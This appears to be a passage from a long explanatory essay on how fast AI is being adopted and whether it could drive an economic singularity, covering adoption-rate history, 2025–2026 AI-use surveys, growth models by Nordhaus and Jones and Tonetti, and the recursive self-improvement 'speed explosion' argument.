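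Kurzweil's own figures show a slower acceleration than he described. Between the telephone of 1876 and the web of 1991, the time an invention took to reach a quarter of Americans fell fivefold, halving about every 50 years. Only the last few inventions come near his rate. From the personal computer of 1975 to the web, the time halved about every 13 years.

The result also depends heavily on the starting date chosen for each technology. Kurzweil counted radio from 1897 and television from 1926, when both were experimental and the public had no regular programmes to receive. *The Internet as Hyperbole* (Hannemyr, 2003) examines this problem in a similar claim, then common in the press, that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people, television 13 and the internet 4. It does not discuss Kurzweil's chart.

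Hannemyr traced the claim to a 1997 graph by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which the US Department of Commerce described in words the following year. The department counted the internet's growth from 1993, when the Mosaic browser came out, although the internet already had millions of American users by 1994. The bank's figures for older media were also flawed, implying that only 28% of Americans used radio in 1960.

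He proposed starting each count when people had settled on what the technology was for and the public could get it. For the telephone he chose 1878, when the first exchange let subscribers call one another. For radio he chose the first commercial station in 1920, for television the end of wartime restrictions in 1945, and for the internet the first commercial providers in 1989. Ten years after these dates, radio had 56 million American users, television 80 million and the internet 79 million. Because the population had grown, the internet had reached a smaller share of Americans than the other two.

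The last column estimates when each technology reached a quarter of the population, the threshold used in Kurzweil's chart. The estimates interpolate between Hannemyr's totals, which he gives for every fifth year.

| Invention | Kurzweil's start | Years to reach a quarter | Hannemyr's start | Years to reach a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 35 | 1878 | about 32 |
| Radio | 1897 | 31 | 1920 | 7–8 |
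| Television | 1926 | 26 | 1945 | 7–8 |
| Internet or web | 1991 | 7 | 1989 | 9–10 |

The two sets of figures differ by no more than about a year on when a quarter of Americans were using each invention. Almost all of the disagreement is about the start dates, and Hannemyr's dates show no acceleration in adoption after 1920.

Hannemyr admitted that there is no single right choice, and his figures are rough because he counted everyone in a household as a user. Even so, the comparison suggests that the chart reflects how much faster inventors and companies turned the web into a usable product than they had radio or television. It gives little reason to think that people take up finished products any faster than they did in the 1920s. The web also had an advantage that radio lacked, since many of its users already owned a computer and a telephone line.

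Faster adoption, even if real, would not show that newer inventions matter as much as older ones. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) denied that technological progress had sped up at all. Nordmann, a philosopher of science born in 1956, compared his own life with his grandmother's, which ran from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and most vaccines, while child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80%. He thought the inventions of his own lifetime had made far less difference. Readers replied with long lists of things he had left out. The comparison can't settle much, because there is no agreed way to weigh a vaccine against a search engine.

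### Adoption lags across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, a 2010 study by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, estimated how many years passed between the invention of a technology and its first use in each country. It covered 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. Records of the first user rarely exist, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date of first use from the shape of the later growth curve. The average lag was 45 years, with large differences between countries and technologies, and newer technologies had shorter lags.

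This supports Kurzweil's view of the direction of change with far more data than he had. But Comin and Hobijn also count from invention, and they measure first use. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that, over two centuries, poorer countries had narrowed the gap with rich ones in how soon they first used a new technology, but had fallen further behind in how intensively they used it.

### Factory electrification

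In his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David explained why a technology can take much longer to come into extensive use than to find its first users. Power companies opened the first central generating stations in the early 1880s. Yet around 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and they did not supply half until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast during the 1920s, forty years after electricity became commercially available.

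A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. This layout favoured compact buildings with several floors, and managers placed the machines that needed the most power nearest the shafts. The first factories to electrify often just replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else.

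The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Factories no longer needed the shafts, so owners could build on a single floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others. These changes required a new building and new ways of working. Many old factories were still profitable, so their owners had little reason to scrap them. Electricity had to become cheaper, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new plants.

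A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps its old procedures is in a similar position to the factory with one big motor. The comparison suggests that modest early gains are a poor guide to the eventual ones. It is less useful for predicting timing, because much of the delay in factories came from buildings that lasted for decades, and companies can replace software and rewrite procedures much sooner. They still have to retrain people, change contracts and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

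### What the surveys of AI use measure

ChatGPT has gained users faster than almost any earlier product. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025, about a tenth of the world's population. A weekly user is anyone who sends at least one message in a week. People can also start using ChatGPT in a minute on a device they already own, which was not true of the telephone or the car.

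For firms, the longest regular series comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, the bureau samples 1.2 million businesses and receives about 20,000 answers every two weeks. At first it asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". Use by this measure rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, to just under 10%. In November 2025 the bureau changed the question to cover use "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 17%, which isn't comparable with the earlier figures.

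The share measured by the wider question has risen steadily since then. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it at between 17% and 20% from December to early May. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's reproduction of the bureau's figures, shows it reaching 24.6% by 4 October 2026.

The bureau then changed the wording again, because a presidential order of 29 September told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Willison (2026) noticed in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that since 19 October the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The first two results under the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms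 that did not know rose from 9.6% to 13.9% when the wording changed, though nobody has established why. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose slightly, from 27% to 28%, so the apparent dip is poor evidence that any firms stopped using it.

Short declines in this survey have misled people before. In September 2025, a widely shared chart by the investment firm Apollo seemed to show large companies giving up on AI, because use at firms with 250 or more employees had fallen from about 14% to 12%. Under the broader question, Willison finds that use at firms of that size rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October.

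Other surveys give much higher figures because their questions and respondents differ. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a data series from Bick, Blandin and Deming, covers employed adults. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had been through the bank's training programme for small businesses.

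| Survey | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms that used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6% (October 2026) |
| Bick and colleagues | US workers who answer yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | 45% (May 2026) |
| Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | Share of the US labour force at firms whose executives report using AI | 78% (November 2025) |
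| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries that actively use AI, according to executives | 69% (published February 2026) |
| Goldman Sachs | Small businesses in its programme that use AI | 86% (August 2026) |

Allen thinks the most important reason for the differences is what each survey counts. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up less than 1% but employ 56%. A survey that counts every firm equally therefore mostly reflects very small firms, while one weighted by employment mostly reflects the large companies that use AI most.

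Weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, applied both methods to the bureau's survey for last winter. It found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. That increase accounts for less than a quarter of the gap between 18% and the Atlanta figure of 78%. The rest must come from other differences, such as how the questions are worded and who answers them. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to say they use AI, and that firms may take the Census question to mean substantial use.

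For a singularity forecast, how deeply people and firms use AI matters more than any of these totals, and most use is still shallow. In Allen's figures for November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, but only 12% used it every day. The executives studied by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Only 15% of the businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

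*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) measures adoption in more detail. Bick and colleagues asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their main tasks they used AI for. The researchers call adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI. But a majority of the workers who did a given task used AI for it in fewer than 3% of tasks, and that share never exceeded 70% for any task. Even among computer scientists, 87% of whom use AI, different people use it for different parts of the job.

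Spending on AI is even more uneven. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports what customers of Ramp, a financial software company, spent on AI in October. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee, while the median for the top 1% of firms was $10,200, about 600 times as much. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American business, but differences this large make the share of firms that use AI a very poor measure of how much work AI does.

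### When half of American firms might use AI

The logistic curve can turn the Census figures into a forecast. About 18% of firms used AI in mid-December 2025 and about 22% in early August 2026, nearly eight months later. The odds that a firm was a user rose from 0.18/0.82, or 0.220, to 0.22/0.78, or 0.282. The growth rate r is the change in the logarithm of the odds divided by the time:

r = ln(0.282 / 0.220) / 8 months ≈ 0.031 a month

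Half of firms will use AI when the odds reach 1, assuming a ceiling of 100% and a constant r. From August 2026 that takes

ln(1 / 0.282) / 0.031 ≈ 40 months

or about 3.4 years, which puts the date near the end of 2029.

Small changes in the inputs move this date a long way.

| Data and ceiling | Half of firms use AI |
|---|---|
| 18% to 22% in eight months, ceiling 100% | late 2029 |
| 17.5% to 22.5%, ceiling 100% | early 2029 |
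| 18.5% to 21.5%, ceiling 100% | early 2031 |
| 18% to 22%, ceiling 60% | spring 2031 |
| 18% to 22%, ceiling 40% | never |
| November 2025 to May 2026 (17.3% to 19.5%), ceiling 100% | late 2030 |
| May to October 2026 (19.5% to 24.6%), ceiling 100% | spring 2028 |

Rounding to the nearest whole percent can by itself shift the answer by two years, and the survey's ordinary fluctuations are larger than the rounding error. Between consecutive surveys in January and February 2026, the share fell from 18.9% to 17.5%, a third of the total rise in the example, and then recovered.

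The level at which adoption will stop rising (the ceiling) is a guess, because the early part of a logistic curve contains almost no information about it. The physicist Theodore Modis fitted such a curve to internet use in the early 2000s and put the ceiling far too low. A ceiling of 100% seems reasonable for AI if the software that every business buys will eventually include it, but by then business owners may not know they are using AI.

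The last two rows of the table show a more basic problem. A logistic curve requires a constant r, but r was more than twice as high between May and October as in the previous six months. The increase may be lasting, perhaps because the models improved, or it may be partly noise.

Firms' own plans have recently been a better guide to adoption over short periods. TechInformed describes a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares how many firms expected to use AI with how many were using it six months later. In 2023 firms were far too optimistic. At the end of 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and slightly more than 21% were using it by then.

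The date also depends on whose adoption is being forecast. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the share of American workers using AI rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. The same method applied to these figures gives a share of 50% by about January 2027. Reaching either milestone would not show that AI does half of anyone's work.

### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument that diffusion will determine how quickly AI changes society. They treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades while remaining under human control. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, adoption by individuals, and diffusion, in which organisations and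 laws adapt. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move, so a laboratory can double a model's test scores in a year without a comparable change in hospitals.

Part of the delay is the time it takes to turn a new method into a product. An AI system that succeeds nine times out of ten makes an impressive demonstration, but it may be useless where failures have serious consequences. Driverless cars needed many years of driving on real roads to become reliable, and developers could not safely hurry that process. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same will be true wherever mistakes can kill people. They observe that hospitals and insurers still rely mainly on simple statistical models that are decades old, partly because staff can understand and check them.

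The later delays come from people and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to need a period of trial and error like the one David described for electrification. They don't count the rapid growth in chatbot users as evidence against this, because most of those people use the technology lightly. The 2026 surveys still support their claim that most users are light users.

Scott Alexander replied in July 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project. He also co-wrote the group's scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. He argued that people were already bringing AI into sensitive work without waiting for their institutions. Doctors and lawyers can consult a chatbot on their phones, whatever their hospital or law firm has decided. He thought that Narayanan and Kapoor had relied too much on evidence from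 older predictive software, which an organisation had to buy and install before anyone could use it.

This informal route works better in some jobs than in others, according to Bick and colleagues' data. Measures of what AI can do predict that 61% of medical secretaries would use it, but only 17% do. The researchers point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. By contrast, 71% of special education teachers use AI, about twice the predicted share, and the researchers suggest that workers often find unexpected uses when they can decide how to do their work. Adoption has therefore been slow in some of the areas where Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to be, and quick where people are free to choose, as Alexander said.

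*AI 2027* accepts that institutions are slow under ordinary conditions, but it doesn't expect conditions to stay ordinary. In its scenario, competition with China gives governments a reason to remove obstacles. It cites the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making aircraft and tanks within a few years. It also expects superhuman AI to plan the changes itself and to begin inside AI companies, where it needs outside customers only for revenue to buy more computing power.

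Much of the dispute therefore depends on how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will become vastly better than people at running organisations or predicting events, so they see no reason for the old limits on the speed of adoption to disappear. Alexander and his colleagues think it will, and that a workforce of fast, expert machines would adapt to a business rather than wait for the business to adapt to them. In November 2025 members of both groups published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems existed, and that an AI able to do almost everything people can do would not be normal if it arrived soon, but they still disagreed about whether such an AI would arrive soon.

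### Slow institutions or missing abilities

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects advanced AI to transform the economy, but he attributes its slow uptake to models that still lack important abilities. In a December 2025 essay, he called talk of slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for these shortcomings. He argued that if AI systems were really equivalent to human workers, firms would take them on faster than they hire people, because an AI could read all of a company's documents in minutes and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself. Firms hire people all the time, even though doing so is slower and riskier. He also noted that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, while AI companies earned a tiny fraction of that.

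His argument shows a limit of the comparison with electricity. An electric motor was a component, and factories had to be redesigned to benefit from it, whereas a new employee mostly fits into the existing organisation. If AI becomes more like an employee than a motor, it might avoid the decades of reorganisation that David described. Firms would still have to decide what the AI may see and sign, and who is liable for its mistakes, but they already make these decisions for contractors.

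Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed with Patel on Patel's podcast in February 2026. He described one fast exponential curve for what the models can do and a second, following the first, for their spread through the economy. He expected AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. Large companies adopted Anthropic's coding tool months after individual programmers did, because their lawyers and security staff had to approve it first. As evidence for the second curve, he cited Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from roughly $100 million in 2023 to around $10 billion in 2025.

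Amodei sells the product, and revenue from a few heavy users can grow quickly while most firms barely change. Ramp finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of its customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Growth in that spending had also slowed by October 2026, to 2.1% a month for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic. But the average price of the models' output fell by 21% that month, which implies that the volume rose by more than a quarter. Use may therefore still be growing quickly.

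In St. Louis Fed data, some workers within most occupations and tasks use AI and most don't, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference. The same models are available to all of them, so the models' limited ability isn't the only obstacle to adoption. People who have used AI for at least six months apply it to more of their tasks, which suggests that learning takes time. That supports Amodei and, to a lesser extent, Narayanan and Kapoor.

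Patel's explanation accounts better for differences between kinds of work. Measures of what AI can do explain roughly half of the variation in use across occupations and tasks. Engineering teams, whose work AI does best, account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer service and support rose from 0.8% of that spending in June to 13.3% in October, much faster than one would expect if every firm needed decades to reorganise. Ramp's customers probably adopt technology faster than most firms, and Ramp is only guessing that the customer service money is going to chatbots that answer customers.

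## When cheaper computing speeds up the whole economy

A firm's new software adds to economic output only if the firm produces more or better goods and services. Economists who study the singularity therefore ask whether computing becomes a larger or smaller part of the economy as it gets cheaper.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin raised this question when Kurzweil's book came out. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber signed John Q (2005), he accepted that computing power doubles every two years, and so grows a thousandfold in twenty. He thought this growth could have two very different results.

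Computers might keep doing mostly the same things, but very fast and almost for free. Their contribution to growth would then shrink to nothing, and because productivity in the rest of the economy had been slowing for decades, growth might nearly stop. Alternatively, digital technology might take over more and more of what people produce, as it already had in photography and music, and each new area would then improve as fast as computers do. Quiggin gave the example of communications, where he estimated technical progress at 4 or 5% a year for decades and at 70% a year from about 1990. He thought a few years of growth at that rate across the economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant, even if it was not quite Kurzweil's singularity.

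Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly the amount people buy responds to its price. If the elasticity e is constant, the quantity they buy varies with the price P as P^(−e). Spending is price times quantity, so it varies as

P · P^(−e) = P^(1−e)

The table applies this to a thousandfold fall in price, which takes twenty years at Quiggin's rate, and to a millionfold fall, which takes forty.

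| Elasticity e | Spending after a thousandfold fall | Spending after a millionfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/32 | 1/1,000 |
| 0.9 | about half | about a quarter |
| 1.0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.1 | about double | about four times |
| 1.5 | about 32 times | 1,000 times |

People use far more computing in every row. Even at an elasticity of 0.9, they buy about 500 times as much after a thousandfold fall in price. But a sector's contribution to growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by how fast it improves. If computing makes up 3% of the economy and doubles in power every two years, it adds about one percentage point to annual growth. If the elasticity is one, computing's share and contribution stay the same. The contribution shrinks over time if the elasticity is below one, and grows until computing dominates the economy if it is above one.

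Quiggin called this a knife-edge because growth continues at its familiar rate of around 3% only if the elasticity is very close to one. He suggested that the elasticity might be that close to one if most problems eventually become like weather forecasting, one of Thorstad's examples of exponential growth in computing power bringing only linear gains.

Quiggin developed this idea eight days later in *Singularity draft review*, where he argued that a task may improve quickly while its easy parts are being solved, but only linearly after that. He described the hard parts as "polynomial in complexity". A reader pointed out that the computing needed for polynomial problems grows much more slowly than exponentially, and Quiggin agreed that he had made a mistake, since his argument works only for problems whose demands grow exponentially. As an example of how little had changed outside computing,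 he said his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from America, as long as his great-grandfather's steamship would have taken. He was not convinced that the singularity was near, but he thought even a small chance of such rapid growth was worth planning for.

In both posts Quiggin guessed that the elasticity was "a bit greater than one", but later data suggest it had already fallen below one. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computers became 10% cheaper each year relative to other goods, that decline implies an elasticity of about 0.85. The earlier rise implies an elasticity above one, so the elasticity evidently changes as people find new uses for computers.

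AI may be raising it again. The income figures come from a 2024 release, too early to reflect most of the recent investment. According to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. The 2025 figure alone equals more than 1% of American output. However, these firms are betting on future demand, and Wachter and Wachter warn that they risk bankruptcy if profits do not grow to match.

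### Nordhaus's model

The Yale economist William Nordhaus built a similar idea into a model of economic growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He sets the threshold for a singularity at growth of more than 20% a year, which would double output in less than four years. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century.

His model relies on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch between things as their relative prices change. On the demand side, consumers would have to shift their spending towards the products of fast-improving industries. On the supply side, firms would have to replace labour with what he calls information capital, such as computers and software. If the elasticity is below one in both cases, even rapid improvement in computers eventually becomes irrelevant, because spending and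 costs become concentrated in whatever improves slowly.

If the elasticity in production is above one, growth accelerates. Information capital gets cheaper, so firms use more of it and its share of income rises towards 100%. Further improvements in it then raise total output almost one for one. Because the economy produces its own information capital, faster growth also supplies more of it. In Nordhaus's example, the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers is constant and information capital improves by 10% a year. Growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Hanson noted in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. Wages also rise faster and faster, even as workers' share of income falls towards zero.

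Nordhaus derived one test from the demand side and six from the supply side, and applied them to American data.

| What a singularity would require | What he found | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods that are getting cheaper fastest | From 1929 to 2012 it shifted slightly the other way | No |
| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, and slightly less after 1990 | No |
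| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | No |
| The stock of capital grows much faster than output | It has grown slightly more slowly than output since 1960 | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Software and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Yes |
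| Wage growth rises | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | No |

Two of the seven tests were positive, and even those suggested a distant date. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share keeps rising at its rate since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level.

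Capital's share can also rise for reasons unrelated to computers. Nordhaus noted that housing and measurement errors might explain much of the increase. A paper on 16 advanced countries (abstract in Marginal Revolution, 2025) attributes much of the fall in labour's share since 1980 to a change in the mix of capital. Machinery replaces workers while buildings require them, and countries have accumulated more machinery relative to buildings.

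### The tests in 2026

Nordhaus called his conclusion tentative and suggested that others keep repeating the tests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs similar tests every month in *Tracking the economic singularity*, using three of the six indicators in the 2021 version of Nordhaus's paper: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because an automated economy might get more output from each unit of capital, which would lower the ratio. If so, the economy's failure on Nordhaus's capital-to-output test was weak evidence against a singularity.

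The tracker has 12 indicators, some of which measure the same thing in different ways. In July 2026, two gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence". Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity showed no break from recent levels. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

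The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The lab calls an indicator strong if it falls in the top 5% of the range the lab would expect had the indicator stayed around its 2010 level. An indicator that has kept rising since before 2010 can therefore qualify without accelerating, and the lab describes both of these as continuing an old upward trend.

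Real interest rates may be a more useful sign, because they can respond before output does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can demand a higher return. The tracker rated interest rates neutral in its June edition and mild evidence in its July edition. Many other things also move interest rates, including government borrowing.

### Weak links

Growth economist Charles Jones attributes the slow response of output to what he calls weak links. Most products require many tasks that can't replace one another. In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, however well its other parts worked. Similarly, when some tasks in an economy speed up, the remaining tasks still limit output.

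Jones and Tonetti calculate how much richer an economy would be if machines could do some of its tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost. Let s be those tasks' present share of total costs and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below one, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula is Amdahl's limit with shares of cost in place of shares of time. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, which reduces the gain to less than 1%. With that value, even if machines took over cognitive work that accounts for a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth.

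That last figure is so low partly because the calculation assumes that output in the remaining tasks stays the same. If the people whose work had been automated moved into those tasks and were equally productive there, the gain would be nearly 80%. This would still be a one-time increase in output, not a permanently higher growth rate.

The pessimism also depends on σ being below one. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of about 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which also count against Nordhaus's condition for a singularity. But those estimates come from periods when machines could do only some kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti treat people and machines as perfect substitutes within each task, so in their model automation can eventually remove the weak links.

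They argue that growth has worked this way in the past. Machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year, but the economy benefits only in the tasks that machines do. They estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving, American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth since then. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". The result is sensitive to those answers. If automation was half as fast as they imply, the minimum gap between the improvement rates of machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

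They project two futures from this history. If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and can eventually do every task, incomes become infinite in about 2060, the same kind of mathematical singularity as in the hyperbolic curve. Growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear. If people remain necessary for even a few per cent of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks.

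Weak links also help explain why some jobs have survived technology that experts expected to eliminate them. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because computers would soon read scans better. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and faster reading makes the rest of their work more valuable. Jones contrasts them with Uber drivers, whose wages he expects to fall because a driverless car does the whole job.

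### The case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu set out the opposing view in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They ask whether AI that can do most human work could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did.

Erdil and Besiroglu first argue that doubling the number of workers and machines should more than double output. With fixed technology, output would only double, but more workers also produce more ideas, which everyone can use at once. For much of history, extra output fed a larger population, which had more ideas and produced still more. That loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy can always spend more of its output on computers that do the work of people. They add that the AI workforce could grow much faster than any human population, and that automating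 many tasks quickly would itself produce a large jump in output.

A simple formula shows how much depends on the price of an artificial worker. If machines do all the work, the economy grows at the rate

g = i · (Y/K) − d

where i is the share of output that people invest, Y/K is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and d is the rate at which capital wears out. Today a dollar of capital goes with about 40 cents of output a year. Investing 20% of output, with 5% of capital wearing out, gives growth of 3%, so full automation would not be explosive by itself. But suppose a $30,000 machine could do any job and produced $60,000 worth of goods a year. Even if 10% of such machines wore out annually, investing 20% of output would give growth of 30%. The example assumes that the ten-thousandth machine's work is worth as much as the first's. Jones would expect its value to fall quickly if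 any necessary task still needed a person.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation, scarce inputs and the difficulty of making AI do what its developers intend. They judge most of them unlikely to be decisive, but think no one should be highly confident of explosive growth. Such growth would require AI that can replace people in nearly all work, governments that allow its use, and enough energy and materials to keep expanding. Earlier studies were also cautious. Andersson Lipcsey (2023), in *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics*, reports that Davidson gave explosive growth a 10% chance by 2100, and that Trammell and Korinek thought it could last until energy or land ran short.

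Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Forecasts also differ on when automation will come. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), notes that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but expects automation sooner and so predicts at least 30%. Past growth supports Jones as long as automation is partial, but it can't settle what would happen if machines could do everything, because there has been no example of that.

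### What productivity figures can show

The simplest objection, made by the Northwestern University economist Robert Gordon, is that American productivity grew fastest in the middle decades of the twentieth century, and computers produced only a temporary revival in growth around 2000. If computing were moving the economy towards a singularity, there should be some sign of it in the growth figures.

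Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, replied in 2015 that the figures miss much of what Silicon Valley produces, because many apps are free and statisticians struggle to measure improvements in quality. Nordhaus answered that businesses buy about three-quarters of information technology, and any benefit to them should appear in their output. Consumers' purchases of it amount to about 2.5% of the economy. He calculated that underestimating their growth by 10 percentage points a year would lower measured productivity growth by 0.025 points, but the correct figure is 0.25. He also valued people's free use of the internet at about $135 billion a year, though his listed assumptions give about $400 billion. With both corrections, the missing growth could be close to 0.4 points a year. That would matter to Gordon's argument that growth has slowed, but it is far too small to hide a singularity.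 Gordon adds that earlier statistics also missed much of the value of inventions such as indoor plumbing and antibiotics.

Defenders of the singularity can better reply that output responds late to new technology, as it did to electrification. In Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, growth takes almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people remain necessary for some. Productivity figures can therefore be evidence against claims that an economic singularity has already begun, but they provide little evidence about whether one will happen later in the century.

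Recent figures have been better. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated in February 2026 that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reports that Stephen Brown of Capital Economics also thinks AI contributed a lot, because the information and communication technology sector produced more in the third quarter of 2025 with fewer workers. One good year can reflect the business cycle, and the lab's tracker still showed no break in productivity growth in July. At 2.7% a year, output per hour would take 26 years to double.

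## Whether AI research can accelerate without wide adoption

Adoption surveys and productivity figures describe what happens outside the companies that build AI. An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described could begin inside those companies, with AI developers as the only users. Nobody would have to retrain a sales force or rewrite a hospital's procedures first, so it could happen even though most American firms barely use AI.

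The strongest reply to the criticism about adoption is that AI research may not need wide adoption to accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model that separates the narrow abilities AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. Only the narrow abilities are part of the self-improvement loop, so AI research could speed up while the rest of the economy grew at its usual rate.

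Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would mostly affect work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, while messier fields lagged behind. That would fall short of what either Good or Clark described. But narrow progress could lead to broad progress, for example if a system built to raise test scores produced a method for learning from far fewer examples.

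### Doublings that take half as long each time

The simplest version of the research loop is an argument that Yudkowsky made in 1996 and Hutter quotes. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because each doubling takes engineers two years of work. Once machines as capable as the engineers take over, the next doubling also takes two years of work. The machines then run twice as fast, so they finish the following two years of work in one calendar year, and the two years after that in six months. The total time is

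2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into the four years after machines reach the human level. The argument does not involve customers. Hutter calls this a speed explosion rather than an intelligence explosion because the machines would think faster but not necessarily better.

The argument assumes that every part of the work speeds up with the machines' thinking. Hutter points out that the faster computers must still be manufactured, which he expects factory robots to do from the machines' designs. If manufacturing and testing add half a year to each doubling, however fast the machines think, the intervals are 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, 9 months and so on, and they never fall below six months.

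| Doublings | Speed | Years needed without a delay | Years needed with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4x | 3 | 4 |
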